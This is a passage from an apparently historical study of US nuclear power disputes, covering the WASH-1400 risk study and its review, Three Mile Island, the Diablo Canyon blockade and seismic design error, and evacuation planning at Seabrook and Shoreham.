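Scientists on both sides then began to collect signatures. In January 1975 the physicist Hans Bethe released a statement by about thirty prominent scientists, who saw no reasonable alternative to more nuclear power. The signers included Edward Teller, known for the hydrogen bomb, and Alvin Weinberg, who had protected the dissenters at Oak Ridge. On 6 August, the thirtieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, UCS answered with a declaration signed by more than 2,000 scientists. They wanted the United States to suspend reactor exports and drastically reduce new plant construction until there was progress on safety, waste and the protection of plutonium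 from theft.

Bethe's signatories were eminent people, several of them with long careers in nuclear work. The UCS list was longer, but most of its signatories had no special knowledge of reactors. Neither list measured the opinion of scientists as a whole. Still, UCS had struggled in 1973 to raise money from fellow scientists for its campaign against licensing, and two years later more than 2,000 of them signed a milder demand. They signed eleven months before the Clamshell's founding meeting, so the occupations cannot explain this gain.

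A study group of physicists took a position between the two lists. Its report, whose summary Physics Today printed in the summer of 1975, recommended a much larger programme of safety research to reduce the remaining uncertainties. The group did not review WASH-1400, but its chairman, Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara, would soon have to do so.

Lochbaum (2008), an engineer who had spent 17 years in the industry before running UCS's nuclear safety project, told a House committee that the group was an advocate of safety and neither an opponent nor a supporter of nuclear power. That matches the wording of the 1975 declaration, though for a utility waiting for a construction permit, this position would have differed little from opposition.

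In February 1976 Robert Pollard, an NRC engineer who managed the agency's safety review of the Indian Point 3 reactor near New York City, resigned and explained why on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He said it would be a matter of luck if Indian Point got through its working life without a major accident. Three engineers had left General Electric's nuclear division in protest that same month. Pollard went to work for UCS in Washington, giving Ford and Kendall a colleague who knew from daily work how the NRC reviewed a plant.

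### The Lewis review

On 1 July 1977 the NRC set up a panel of seven under Lewis to review WASH-1400, the criticisms of it, and the proper use of such methods in licensing. The members included an official of the Environmental Protection Agency, an engineer from the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, but no one from UCS.

The NRC said it had acted on letters from Morris Udall, chairman of the House committee on interior affairs, who had misgivings about the study and particularly about its Executive Summary. UCS credited the seriousness of the scientific criticism, including its own. Each account suited the organization that gave it, but the two are compatible, since a congressman's doubts about a technical report usually start with somebody who has read it. They explain the date better than the mass arrests at Seabrook two months earlier,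 and neither the NRC nor UCS mentioned the occupations.

UCS published its full critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), that August, and Ford appeared before the panel. Thirteen months later, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) published the panel's findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They called WASH-1400 a conscientious and honest effort and a large advance on earlier work, but found it "defective in many important ways".

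The panel agreed with the critics about the handling of common causes. For example, Rasmussen's team had estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the chain reaction, would all fail to go in. The team calculated two extremes: one in a trillion if the rods failed independently, and one in a million if one failure in a hundred made all the other rods fail too. It then took the square root of their product, one in a billion. The panel wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". Nobody had any reason to think the true figure was at that midpoint, and an ordinary average would have been hundreds of times higher.

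The study's treatment of Browns Ferry was not much better. To estimate how likely the fire had been to melt the core, the team needed the chance that the last four relief valves would fail earlier than they did. It treated the failure as random, with an average time of five and a half hours, because the valves had failed after that long. But they had failed because their shared air supply ran out. The panel remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

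The panel also thought the team had extended its results from two reactors to about a hundred without allowing for the extra uncertainty. The team had claimed its result was accurate to within a factor of five either way. The panel was sure that range was too narrow but could not say by how much.

The panel's view of the Executive Summary was close to what UCS had argued in 1974. The summary compared nuclear accidents with car crashes, drownings and hurricanes, but counted only people who would die soon after a nuclear accident, leaving out later cancers. Reviewers had repeatedly asked the study's staff to change the label "fatalities" to "early fatalities", but the staff had not done so. The panel concluded that the summary described the report poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

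But the panel found errors in both directions and would not say that the risk was higher than Rasmussen had claimed. For instance, the study overstated the risk by giving operators no credit for improvising, which had saved Browns Ferry. Lewis later said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the panel had no reason to think the team had overstated or understated the risk, only that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. The utilities' researchers argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study was probably too pessimistic and could have been too optimistic by a factor of four at most. Neither group supported UCS's factor of 400.

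The panel also did not accept MacKenzie's view that the method itself was unreliable. It wrote that event trees and fault trees were just a way of applying logic, and it urged the NRC to use them more. Von Hippel, however, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be confident that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already shown them to be.

The sharpest disagreement was over honesty. UCS's book had examined how the study handled quality assurance, the checks meant to ensure that a plant's parts and workmanship match the design. A team member named Gilbert had written memoranda setting out two approaches, either to collect only material showing that the checks worked or to use the faults that government inspectors had found in the field. He recommended the second, and the team appears to have followed him at first, but the final report left out a long section on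 quality assurance. Ford told the panel that this was deliberate dishonesty and asked for an investigation.

The panel interviewed Gilbert, searched the files and found the charge "without merit", because the team had rejected the dishonest approach. But it said that even considering that approach deserved "strong disapprobation". Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the review.

Gilbert's explanation helps Ford's case a little. He wrote to the panel that the omitted pages were accurate and favorable to the inspectors, but that leaving them out had been the right decision because "professional intervenors" could have used them to support their worst fears. The study team said only that the section was not relevant to its task. Gilbert's letter shows that at least one member approved of omitting true findings because of who might quote them, but it doesn't prove that his superiors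 omitted them for the same reason.

The panel also had complaints about the critics. It wrote that "peer comment" in the reactor debate had come to mean anything that anybody wrote, with or without expertise or evidence, and that the responsible comments were lost among the rest. Part of the NRC's staff had reacted with something close to a "siege mentality". Lewis and colleagues listed UCS, the Environmental Protection Agency and the American Physical Society among the organisations that had responded to the study. They said that these organisations varied in expertise and motive, but did not rate them individually.

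### What the NRC withdrew

The commissioners discussed the review on 13 October 1978. On 1 November Ford and Weiss delivered their letter by hand, with a draft of the statement they wanted the NRC to issue. They argued that WASH-1400 was the only systematic attempt the government had made to show that the risk from reactors was low. If the study was unsound, they said, the NRC had no technical basis for licensing new plants or for letting 70 existing ones run. As they understood it, the staff thought nothing needed to change because it had never relied on the study for licensing. Ford and Weiss replied that the staff had relied on it when convenient, for example in its response to the Browns Ferry fire, and that if the staff hadn't used it, it had been licensing plants on unsupported judgement.

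They also cited the NRC's own list of unresolved safety problems, published in January 1978. The list included a concern UCS had raised in 1972, that steam from the core of General Electric reactors might divert the emergency spray from the hottest fuel.

The argument depends on who bears the burden of proof. Discrediting an estimate does not show that the true risk is high, and the courts had already accepted "reasonable assurance" without a numerical estimate of risk. But the law required the NRC to find each plant safe enough, and the letter fairly challenged the agency to explain how it did so.

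UCS's draft would have had the NRC withdraw the whole study as an official document and open a rulemaking on six questions. One was whether licensing overlooked important accidents such as meltdowns. The NRC classed the worst accidents as "incredible" and left them out of its reviews. Another was whether reactors near large populations were safe enough. In the meantime the commissioners would consider suspending new permits and have the staff prepare a plan for an orderly shutdown of reactors. Ford and Weiss acknowledged that the economic and political repercussions would be enormous. They expected the NRC to "move swiftly to correct the public relations aspect of this problem" and worried that it would stop there.

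On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary of WASH-1400. It called the peer review inadequate and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the Lewis review to everyone known to have received the study, to distribute it only with the review, and to check how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study. It also said it supported wider use of the same methods. It announced no rulemaking on UCS's questions and no pause in licensing.

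UCS got the correction it had wanted since 1974, and the NRC took the steps UCS had requested on circulating the review, but UCS got nothing on licences. The NRC credited Udall and the Lewis panel for the change and did not name UCS.

By then UCS had more resources than it did during the cooling hearings. Its letter of November 1978 listed addresses in both Cambridge and Washington, and Weiss belonged to a Washington law firm. So someone was paying for more than the $200,000 campaign of the early 1970s, but the offices and lawyers do not show who gave the money or why. Determining whether the Seabrook arrests attracted donors or drove them away would require UCS's membership and income figures for each year from 1975 to 1980.

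The letter also does not mention Seabrook. Ford and Weiss referred to "growing public controversy" over nuclear safety, but only as one of the AEC's reasons for starting the study in 1972. They had little reason to bring up site occupiers in a letter to a regulator, so the omission is poor evidence of what they thought about civil disobedience.

### Cables and connectors

On 4 November 1977, six months after the mass arrests, UCS also asked the NRC for emergency action on the fire protection of electrical cables and on whether electrical components would keep working in the heat, steam and radiation of an accident, according to the NRC's *Petition for Emergency and Remedial Action* (1980). The NRC called the second issue environmental qualification. The petition drew on tests that Sandia Laboratory, a government weapons and energy laboratory, had run on electrical connectors and on how fire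 spreads along cables.

The commissioners met on the emergency question within a week, on 11 November, according to the transcript of a later NRC meeting. They issued an order on 13 April 1978. UCS asked them on 2 May to reconsider, and they took two more years to answer. Meanwhile the staff kept UCS informed. After Underwriters Laboratories ran a fire-protection test in September 1978, the NRC put UCS on the list to receive the preliminary analyses, ahead of the NRC's own secretary's office.

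The second order, issued on 27 May 1980, gave the owners of all operating reactors until 30 June 1982 to show that their safety-related electrical equipment could survive an accident, but it did not shut down the plants. The NRC's *Commission Memorandum and Order on Equipment Qualification* (1980) went out to all reactor owners and applicants that June. When the NRC later suspended the deadline without asking for public comment, UCS sued, and in 1983 a federal appeals court ruled in its favor.

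Two days after the May order, the NRC proposed a fire rule for older plants. The Washington law firm Debevoise & Liberman quickly requested a hearing and more time to comment and comply, in its *Request for Hearing, Extension of Comment Period, Extension of Implementation Schedule* (1980). The final rule, issued later that year, required plants to separate the cables of a main safety system from those of its backup. The Browns Ferry fire had shown the need for such a rule without UCS's help. Compliance was slow, and in May 2017 UCS was still petitioning the NRC about reactors that had used interim measures for decades.

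Much of UCS's work by now consisted of filings like this. In October 1978 the NRC exempted suppliers of ordinary commercial parts from one of its safety rules without advance notice, and UCS and the Natural Resources Defense Council objected in their joint *Comments on Amendments to 10 CFR Part 21 and Request for Amendment*. Such filings were unlikely to make the evening news, but UCS's 1977 petition led the NRC to set a binding deadline for every operating reactor in the country, even though the agency had refused to halt a single licence at UCS's request.

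### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The emergency cooling system came on, but the operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water in the system, and reduced the flow. About half the core melted, though nobody knew this until engineers looked inside years later.

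The containment building held, and little radiation escaped. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area.

The leak was small, unlike the huge pipe break that UCS and the AEC had fought over in 1972, and the emergency cooling worked until operators turned it down. WASH-1400 had anticipated this kind of accident better than either side in the cooling hearings, identifying small leaks, routine upsets and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

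The accident counted somewhat against the study's overall estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. American plants had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years. At the study's estimate, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about one in fifty, and at the pessimistic end of the team's claimed error it was about one in ten. A single event cannot settle the true rate, but this one made the Lewis panel's view that the error band was too narrow more plausible.

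President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and that October it called for fundamental changes at the NRC and in the industry. The NRC issued no new operating licences for most of a year. It required instruments that showed directly whether a relief valve was open, better training and control rooms, and a technical adviser on every shift. It also rewrote its emergency planning rules, which later became the main obstacle to Seabrook's licence. In June 1980 the commissioners stopped leaving the worst accidents out of their environmental reviews, and that autumn they began to consider rules for reactors with melted cores. In a November 1978 letter, UCS had asked the NRC to reopen both subjects. The NRC did not act then, and it would be hard to argue that the letter led it to act in 1980.

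UCS did gain a place in the proceedings that followed. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, Unit 1, had been shut down for refuelling, and the NRC would not let it restart without a hearing. UCS became a party to the hearing, and on 18 January 1980 Weiss sent the hearing board UCS's answers to the NRC staff's first set of written questions. The board admitted other groups too, so UCS's admission is not strong evidence that it had been singled out. Unit 1 did not run again until October 1985.

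In September 1979 UCS also asked the NRC to shut down the reactors at Indian Point, which Pollard had worked on earlier, because so many people lived near them. The NRC left the two working reactors running but ordered a special hearing on their risks, which it had never done for operating plants on such grounds. The hearing relied heavily on event trees and fault trees, and in 1985 the commissioners decided that both reactors could stay open.

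## Diablo Canyon, 1977 to 1985: a blockade and a design error

In September 1981 police arrested about 1,900 people who were blockading the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, on the California coast near San Luis Obispo. Later that month the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), told the NRC that it had used the wrong drawing when designing the first reactor to withstand earthquakes. The NRC suspended the plant's licence in November, and the reactor did not start until 1984. The timing alone does not show that the blockade had anything to do with PG&E's disclosure.

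### The Hosgri fault

The AEC gave PG&E its construction permits in April 1968 and November 1970. The design allowed for a magnitude 8.5 earthquake on the San Andreas fault, 48 miles away, and for smaller shocks closer in. According to the joint intervenors' appeal brief, two exploration geologists had found another fault offshore in the late 1960s, but the AEC's staff learned of it only in July 1973, from a PG&E report, when construction was well under way. The fault, called the Hosgri, passes about three and a half miles from the plant. In January 1974 PG&E met government geologists and AEC staff to discuss it. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Summary of Meeting Held to Discuss Recent Offshore Explorations* (1974) records that a representative of Friends of the Earth attended but did not take part.

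The US Geological Survey decided that the fault could produce an earthquake of magnitude 7.5, so PG&E had to recalculate whether the half-built plant could survive one. The San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local women's group, had already taken legal action against the plant. With several other opponents, they argued the earthquake question before the licensing board as "joint intervenors". Lawyers from a public-interest firm in Los Angeles represented them, and their expert witnesses included James Brune, a geophysicist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Richard Hubbard, one of the three engineers who had left General Electric in protest in 1976, also worked on their case.

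The licensing board ruled for PG&E in September 1979, and an appeal board agreed in June 1981. Governor Jerry Brown then asked the commissioners to review the ruling. PG&E's *Response of Applicant Pacific Gas and Electric to Petition for Review* (1981) lists the four points he disputed, all of which affected how hard the plant had to be able to shake:

- *Magnitude saturation* is the idea that, close to a fault, a bigger earthquake does not shake the ground much harder.
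- *Effective acceleration* is a design figure set below the peak that an instrument would record, because a very brief peak does little damage to a building.
- The *tau effect* is the smoothing of the ground's motion by a large, stiff foundation.
- *Seismic focusing* is the extra shaking at a site when the break in the fault runs towards it.

The first three made PG&E's task easier, but the fourth made it harder. According to the joint intervenors, the commissioners extended their deadline 13 times and in March 1982 declined, by a vote of 2-2-1, to review the ruling.

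UCS is not known to have taken part in the case. It is not on the list of parties, lawyers and consultants who received copies of the NRC's *Diablo Canyon Unit 1* (1981), a letter to PG&E about the design errors, though it could have helped informally.

### The Abalone Alliance at the gates

According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, seventy activists founded the Abalone Alliance in May 1977, taking the Clamshell and the German occupation at Wyhl as their models. That month another local group released 2,000 helium balloons at PG&E's headquarters to represent drifting radiation. The Alliance first sent people onto the plant's land in August 1977, when police arrested about 50 of them. A year later police arrested almost 500.

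The Alliance saved its largest action for when the plant was ready to run. On 9 September 1981 an NRC appeal board approved PG&E's security plan, and the organisers sent out the alert. They wanted to stop workers from loading fuel and starting low-power tests. On 14 September The Christian Science Monitor's *How protesters plan to pull switch on Diablo nuclear project* reported that the commissioners would probably vote on the testing licence on 21 September.

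*The Diablo Canyon Blockade 1981*, a participants' account on FoundSF, reports that blockaders at the camp had childcare, first aid and nonviolence training, and that area churches sent hundreds of hot meals a night. Many neighbouring landowners said they would not ask the police to arrest people crossing their land. The Clamshell had fared worse with landowners at Seabrook in 1978. *The Diablo blockade*, in the Alliance's own newspaper, put the press corps at 2,000 and called it the largest for any event since the launch of the Space Shuttle.

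Sources put the length of the blockade at between ten and twenty days, depending partly on whether they count its slow end. The Press' *More flaws in new N-plant* (1981) gave 1,901 arrests the following month, and Pacific Standard's *The No Nukes That Turned to Slow Nukes* (2011) gives 1,960. The commissioners voted on 21 September, as expected, and the next day the staff issued the licence, which allowed PG&E to load fuel and run tests at up to 5 per cent of full power.

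### The wrong drawing

On the day of the vote, a PG&E engineer became suspicious of a drawing. *Power play* (Georges 1992) calls him Jim Horn, aged 24, while a Boulder Weekly report on climbing grants in his memory calls him John Horn, aged 25. He worked in the group that designed pipe hangers and was checking the second reactor, still under construction, in response to a 1979 NRC bulletin. The bulletin told utilities to make sure they had installed their piping the way their earthquake calculations assumed.

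The two reactor buildings are mirror images. *Abnormal Occurrence Recommendation* (Dircks, 1982), a draft notice by the NRC's staff, traces the mistake to 8 March 1977, when PG&E gave its earthquake consultant, URS/John A. Blume and Associates, a drawing of the second building. Blume's engineers knew which building the drawing showed but not that the two were mirror images, so they assumed that the first had the same layout. PG&E took the results to be for the first building and flipped them for the second, so both were wrong.

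The drawing showed a ring-shaped space about 18 feet wide between two walls of the containment building. Five heavy cooling fans hang there, and they largely determine how hard each part of the ring would shake up and down in an earthquake. Because engineers worked from the wrong fan positions, they designed some pipe supports for too little shaking and others for too much. Some of the pipes were for emergency core cooling, the system UCS had argued over in 1972. NRC staff explained the mistake with a figure from PG&E's report on the Hosgri fault, so the error had evidently entered during the recalculation meant to show that the plant could withstand an earthquake on that fault.

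The engineer told his supervisor, and over the next few days the question went up through the company. Blume confirmed the mistake on 25 September. On Sunday the 27th the plant superintendent told the NRC's inspector at the site, and on Monday PG&E reported it in writing and promised not to load fuel until the NRC agreed. Pacific Standard dates the disclosure to the last day of summer, as the last protesters left. NRC records put it almost a week later, and the engineer noticed the error around the date Pacific Standard gives. The blockade was still "slowly fizzling" when The Christian Science Monitor's *Diablo Canyon blockade* (1981) appeared on 30 September.

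### From a postponement to a suspension

The staff briefed the commissioners that same day (NRC, *Briefing on Diablo Canyon*, 1981). Commissioner Peter Bradford asked why the agency's own review had not caught the mistake. Harold Denton, who ran reactor regulation, said that the staff audited methods and a system or two, and that finding one slip of this kind could take thousands of man-years. James Knight, a staff specialist, added that even an audit of this area would probably have missed it, because nobody would normally check whether an engineer had picked the right page. PG&E hoped to redo the affected calculations in about ten days. Darrell Eisenhut, another senior official, said the work might well involve a lot of computing and lead to very little physical change.

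In October, however, NRC inspectors reviewed files at PG&E and Blume and found that PG&E had not imposed the required quality controls on its safety-related service contractors until late 1977 or early 1978. Much of its work with Blume had been informal. Inspectors and consultants also found that PG&E had used out-of-date figures for cable supports and left out two shock absorbers that its own analysis called for. The Christian Science Monitor's *US panel spots key errors in A-plant's quake safety* reported that they also found PG&E had apparently underestimated the weight of equipment. The first mistake alone required changes to 31 pipe supports. An NRC spokesman wondered what "an army of highly trained experts" would find if one young engineer had found this much.

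On 19 November the commissioners suspended the licence. The NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981) said they would not have issued it in September had they known about the errors. PG&E had to pay for an independent check of all its earthquake-related contract work from before June 1978. A staff letter of the same day required a check of other contracts and PG&E's own design work before the plant could exceed 5 per cent power. The governor and the joint intervenors got 15 days to comment on the choice of reviewers and another 15 to comment on the reviewers' plan.

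Commissioner Thomas Roberts agreed with the checks but dissented on two points. He thought suspension unnecessary because the reactor was empty and PG&E had promised in writing to keep it that way, a promise the NRC had relied on in court nine days earlier. He also thought the agency was abdicating its duty to judge for itself by asking PG&E's opponents for comments.

### Repairs and the bill

By early 1982 the NRC was investigating whether PG&E had misled it about seeing drafts of the independent consultant's report. In June the joint intervenors asked the appeal board to reopen the quality assurance issue, and it did. The commissioners allowed fuel loading in 1983. On 20 March 1984 the appeal board decided the design issues in PG&E's favour, with a condition on one cooling system, and the commissioners then restored the low-power licence.

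Isa Yin, an NRC inspector, raised concerns about the piping that led to seven conditions on the restored licence, and senior staff formed a panel to examine Yin's concerns. The NRC issued the full-power licence later in 1984. In July of that year, the joint intervenors tried to reopen the earthquake question with new studies of the Hosgri fault, but the appeal board refused. By October 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Region* (1985), the first reactor was back at full output after a brief shutdown and the second was running at 30 per cent in tests.

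How much the error cost is uncertain. Pacific Standard gives an original budget of about $300 million and a final cost of $5.52 billion. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #100*, written for UCS, says that the designers assumed each of the five cooling fans weighed 45,000 pounds when it weighed 150,000, and that PG&E had spent $4.2 billion by the summer of 1981 and had to spend another $1.6 billion before the plant could start. Reporters in 1981 put the plant's cost at only $2 billion to $2.3 billion, which would make the later increase about twice Lochbaum's. Neither increase separates the cost of repairs from interest, inflation and the second reactor. In April 1988 the California Public Utilities Commission (1988) was still reviewing whether PG&E's costs had been reasonable. It took the NRC's findings on the suspension as established and told the parties not to reargue them.

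### What the blockade contributed

Public attention arguably made the error harder to pass over. When NRC staff wrote up the problem on 28 September, they expected press interest but recorded that neither they nor PG&E planned a news release. PG&E had issued one by the next day, and the local congressman, Leon Panetta, wrote to the NRC on 1 October. At the briefing, Commissioner John Ahearne said nothing required PG&E to hurry, since the reactor held no fuel. Eisenhut agreed, except that the area had been "very sensitive", and he had pushed the company for an early meeting. He also mentioned that engineers at the North Anna plant in Virginia had made a similar mistake about symmetry not long before, and the only consequence he described was a reanalysis.

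But nothing connects the blockade to the discovery. The engineer was doing work that the NRC had requested in its 1979 bulletin, and he went further than it required. PG&E's new licence obliged it to report the problem promptly, and the company stopped loading fuel before the public knew. The "sensitive" remark probably referred to the litigation, because Eisenhut's next words were that the matter was pending before other parties. The litigation also explains why the briefing was public. The NRC's lawyer said that the commissioners could legally hear the staff in private but, because the discussion might touch on contested issues, advised them to do it openly and give the parties a week to respond.

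The errors together would probably have stopped the licence even without the blockade. One wrong drawing might have delayed PG&E by only a few weeks, as the company had hoped. The findings of the October inspection turned that delay into a suspension, and they were serious enough that even Roberts wanted the checks. North Anna is a poor comparison because Eisenhut did not suggest that anyone had found a similar failure of quality control there.

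Some of those arrested felt vindicated by the errors. Terry Lamphier, one of a dozen defendants in a test trial in May 1982, told Pacific Standard that policymakers heard the message and that no utility ordered a new reactor for decades. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before 1981. At the trial, the defendants argued that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm, and called experts in nuclear engineering, economics, public health and ethics. Their lawyer, Richard Frishman, liked to think that the protests had added to political opposition to new plants, but he did not believe they had directly affected policy.

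The blockade probably affected the NRC, if at all, in the two places where the commissioners went further than Roberts thought necessary. In January 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, wrote to Panetta that the timing of the discovery was "unfortunate" and had understandably hurt the public's view of licensing. He said the governor and the joint intervenors would be able to comment because the check had to be credible. So the legal opponents gained access partly because the NRC was worried about public trust. Two thousand reporters at the gates may have added to that worry, but the NRC already had reason for it, having licensed the plant six days before hearing about the drawing.

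## Evacuation plans at Seabrook and Shoreham, 1978 to 1990

The hardest question at Seabrook and Shoreham, both finished plants, was whether people nearby could evacuate after an accident. State and county governments had much more say in this than in whether Diablo Canyon could survive an earthquake, which was ultimately for the NRC to decide. Seabrook received its full-power licence in 1990. Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, cost about $6 billion but never ran commercially. Seabrook's main owner was in trouble before evacuation became the main issue, because of a dispute over who should pay for the plant while it was being built.

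### Charging customers for an unfinished plant

Public Service Company of New Hampshire owned half of Seabrook, so it had to pay half the construction bills. According to the New Hampshire Supreme Court (1980), it raised the money by selling stock and borrowing, and then needed income to pay the dividends and interest. State regulators let it collect this income from its customers by counting "construction work in progress" among the investments on which it based its rates, so households were paying for the reactor years before it would supply them with electricity.

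Governor Thomson supported the construction charges, and Hugh Gallen, his Democratic opponent in 1978, promised to end them. Gallen won by 133,133 votes to 122,464, according to the New Hampshire Manual's *General Election, 1978*. Kreis, who represents utility customers as the state's Consumer Advocate, credits the charges with the upset. The National Governors Association credits a split among Republicans after former governor Wesley Powell lost the primary to Thomson and ran as an independent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Conservative Thomson tries New Hampshire comeback*, published during his 1980 campaign to regain the office, attributed the defeat only partly to the charges.

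These explanations can all be true. Without Powell in the race, Thomson would have needed a net gain of more than 10,669 votes from Powell's voters to beat Gallen, and some of those voters may have left Thomson over their electric bills. The occupations had kept Seabrook in the news for two years, which may have helped Gallen. But he campaigned on electric bills, and the Global Nonviolent Action Database lists him among the Clamshell's opponents.

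Gallen signed a ban on the charges on 7 May 1979. To leave no loophole, the drafters stated in three successive sentences that a utility could not charge customers for a plant until it was serving them. From then on the company had to finance Seabrook with borrowed money, and each year of delay added to its debts without bringing in income.

In June 1984 Public Service asked the state for permission to issue up to $425 million in securities, more than four times its largest previous request. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, the Consumer Advocate and the Conservation Law Foundation took part in the case, according to the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Appeal of Seacoast Anti-Pollution League*. That year the plant's owners cancelled the second reactor, which was about a quarter complete and had cost $800 million. Public Service eventually cut its share of Seabrook to 35 per cent.

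### A rule that needed the neighbours' help

Before Three Mile Island, state and local governments could choose whether to write emergency plans for the area around a reactor. President Carter's commission on the accident found that "an atmosphere of almost total confusion" had dominated the response outside the plant, as the appeals judge Wald (1984) recalled in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

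In August 1980 the NRC made these plans a condition of running a reactor. A company applying for an operating licence had to submit its own emergency plan and those of the surrounding state and local governments. The plans had to cover evacuation within about ten miles. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assessed the off-site plans, and the NRC then had to find "reasonable assurance" that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken". The rule set sixteen standards. For example, the authorities had to be able to warn the public within about 15 minutes of hearing from the plant, and had to rehearse the plans in a full-scale exercise during the year before the licence. The NRC could shut down a running plant if serious deficiencies remained after four months.

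A utility has no authority to close roads or order people out of their homes. If the governor and the county refused to take part in evacuation planning, the NRC would have trouble finding that protective measures "will be taken", and it could not issue a licence without that finding. The refusal would also come at the worst time for the company, after it had paid for the plant.

Some of those who commented on the draft rule warned that it would defeat Congress's intention to keep states and localities from vetoing reactors. The NRC acknowledged that inaction by state and local governments might stop some plants, but replied that these governments could already do so through zoning and the regulation of electricity rates. It noted, though, that they usually made such decisions once, when a company chose a site, while emergency planning needed their cooperation repeatedly. It expected officials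 to act "as partners in this undertaking". Walker writes that the agency did not anticipate that any of them would withhold cooperation to keep a plant closed.

It was right about most places. GAO (1984), the auditing arm of Congress, found that state and local governments had developed and tested plans for all 54 operating plant sites. Congress had been more cautious than the NRC. Its 1980 law funding the agency allowed a licence based on a "State, local, or utility plan" that gave reasonable assurance of safety, so a company could in principle write the plan alone. The NRC did not explain in its rule how it would judge such a plan.

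### UCS and the emergency exercises

In July 1982 the NRC took the exercises out of the licensing hearings. It would still withhold a full-power licence until an exercise had gone satisfactorily, but its staff would judge the results after the hearing closed. The agency argued that an exercise meant more if it took place shortly before the plant started, and that it could not keep a hearing open for that long.

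UCS petitioned the NRC to restore the hearings and sued at the same time. It relied on section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, which entitles people affected by a licensing decision to a hearing. The NRC denied the petition, but in 1984 two of the three appeals judges ruled for UCS. Judge Wald reasoned that the agency could decide which matters bore on a licence, but once it had decided that the exercises did, it could not keep them out of the hearing for the sake of efficiency. The NRC had won earlier cases by insisting on the section's literal wording, and Wald wrote that it "must take the bitter with the sweet". The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

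The court's ruling let opponents of any unlicensed plant challenge how an exercise had gone, with evidence and cross-examination, but it did not find fault with any evacuation plan. It therefore mainly helped states, counties and local groups that were fighting a particular plant. UCS had also made officials defend their judgements in public during the cooling hearings, but this time it won outright.

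### Two refusals

In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced a plant at Shoreham that would cost $65 million to $75 million and open in 1973. In 1968 it decided to build a bigger reactor, and construction lasted from 1973 to 1984. By the late 1970s the estimated cost was approaching $2 billion. Low productivity on the site and design changes ordered by the NRC caused part of the increase.

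On 3 June 1979, nearly ten weeks after Three Mile Island, the SHAD Alliance, which had copied the Clamshell's methods, brought about 18,000 people to Shoreham. About 500 of them climbed the fence to occupy the site. Police made 571 arrests by one count, while another source gives a crowd of 15,000 and 600 arrests. The demonstration was the largest Long Island had seen, but construction continued.

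The 1980 rule gave Suffolk County leverage because the county could refuse to cooperate with evacuation planning. The county hired its own experts to study an evacuation, and on 17 February 1983 its legislature voted 15 to 1 that people could not safely leave after a serious accident. Residents who drove off Long Island would have to travel at least 60 miles, back through New York City, to reach the bridges. The new governor, Mario Cuomo, ordered state officials not to approve any evacuation plan that LILCO sponsored.

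The plant's supporters replied, correctly, that the rule did not require plans for evacuating the whole island. But their argument depended on people outside the ten-mile zone staying home. At Three Mile Island far more people had left than the governor advised to go, so the county had reason to worry about the roads beyond the zone.

Suffolk County's experts had an easier task than UCS had in the cooling hearings, where it had to convince the AEC, which had its own experts and wrote the decision. The county's experts had to convince only the county legislature, because under the 1980 rule the county's refusal to adopt an evacuation plan was itself an obstacle to the licence. Their subject was traffic, so they did not need to know more about reactors than the NRC did.

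SHAD's contribution is harder to judge. A *Newsday* poll found that 43 per cent of Long Islanders opposed the plant in 1981, two years after the demonstration, and 74 per cent did in 1986. The county's vote, Hurricane Gloria in 1985 (after which LILCO took nearly two weeks to restore everyone's power) and the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 all came between the two polls. Without a comparable poll from before June 1979, it is impossible to tell whether the demonstration raised opposition to 43 per cent or brought out people who were already opposed. More than two dozen local groups kept up the campaign through the 1980s with lobbying, advertising and rallies, and they probably did more to strengthen politicians' opposition than a single day of arrests.

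At Seabrook, the League had asked the NRC to revoke the construction permit because people could not evacuate the area. The NRC refused to hold a hearing, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in October 1982. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. NRC* (1982), the judges held that building the plant did not itself endanger the public and that the company had not violated its permit. The two-stage licensing system had again delayed a hard question until the company had spent its money on construction.

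The company finished the first reactor in 1986. Its emergency zone crossed the state line and included six Massachusetts towns. Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit evacuation plans for them, largely because of Chernobyl, according to Walker. He argued that nobody could clear the coast safely in summer, when beach traffic jammed its narrow roads. (A UCS representative said after Chernobyl that nuclear power was "inherently dangerous", which went further than the group's usual claim to be an advocate of safety.)

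Some New Hampshire towns refused too, but their refusal counted for little because the state did not support them. State officials worked with federal agencies on a plan, and in March 1988 the state Supreme Court upheld the company's right to put up warning sirens in Rye and Hampton Falls, according to a letter from the company's lawyer in the NRC's files.

### The realism rule

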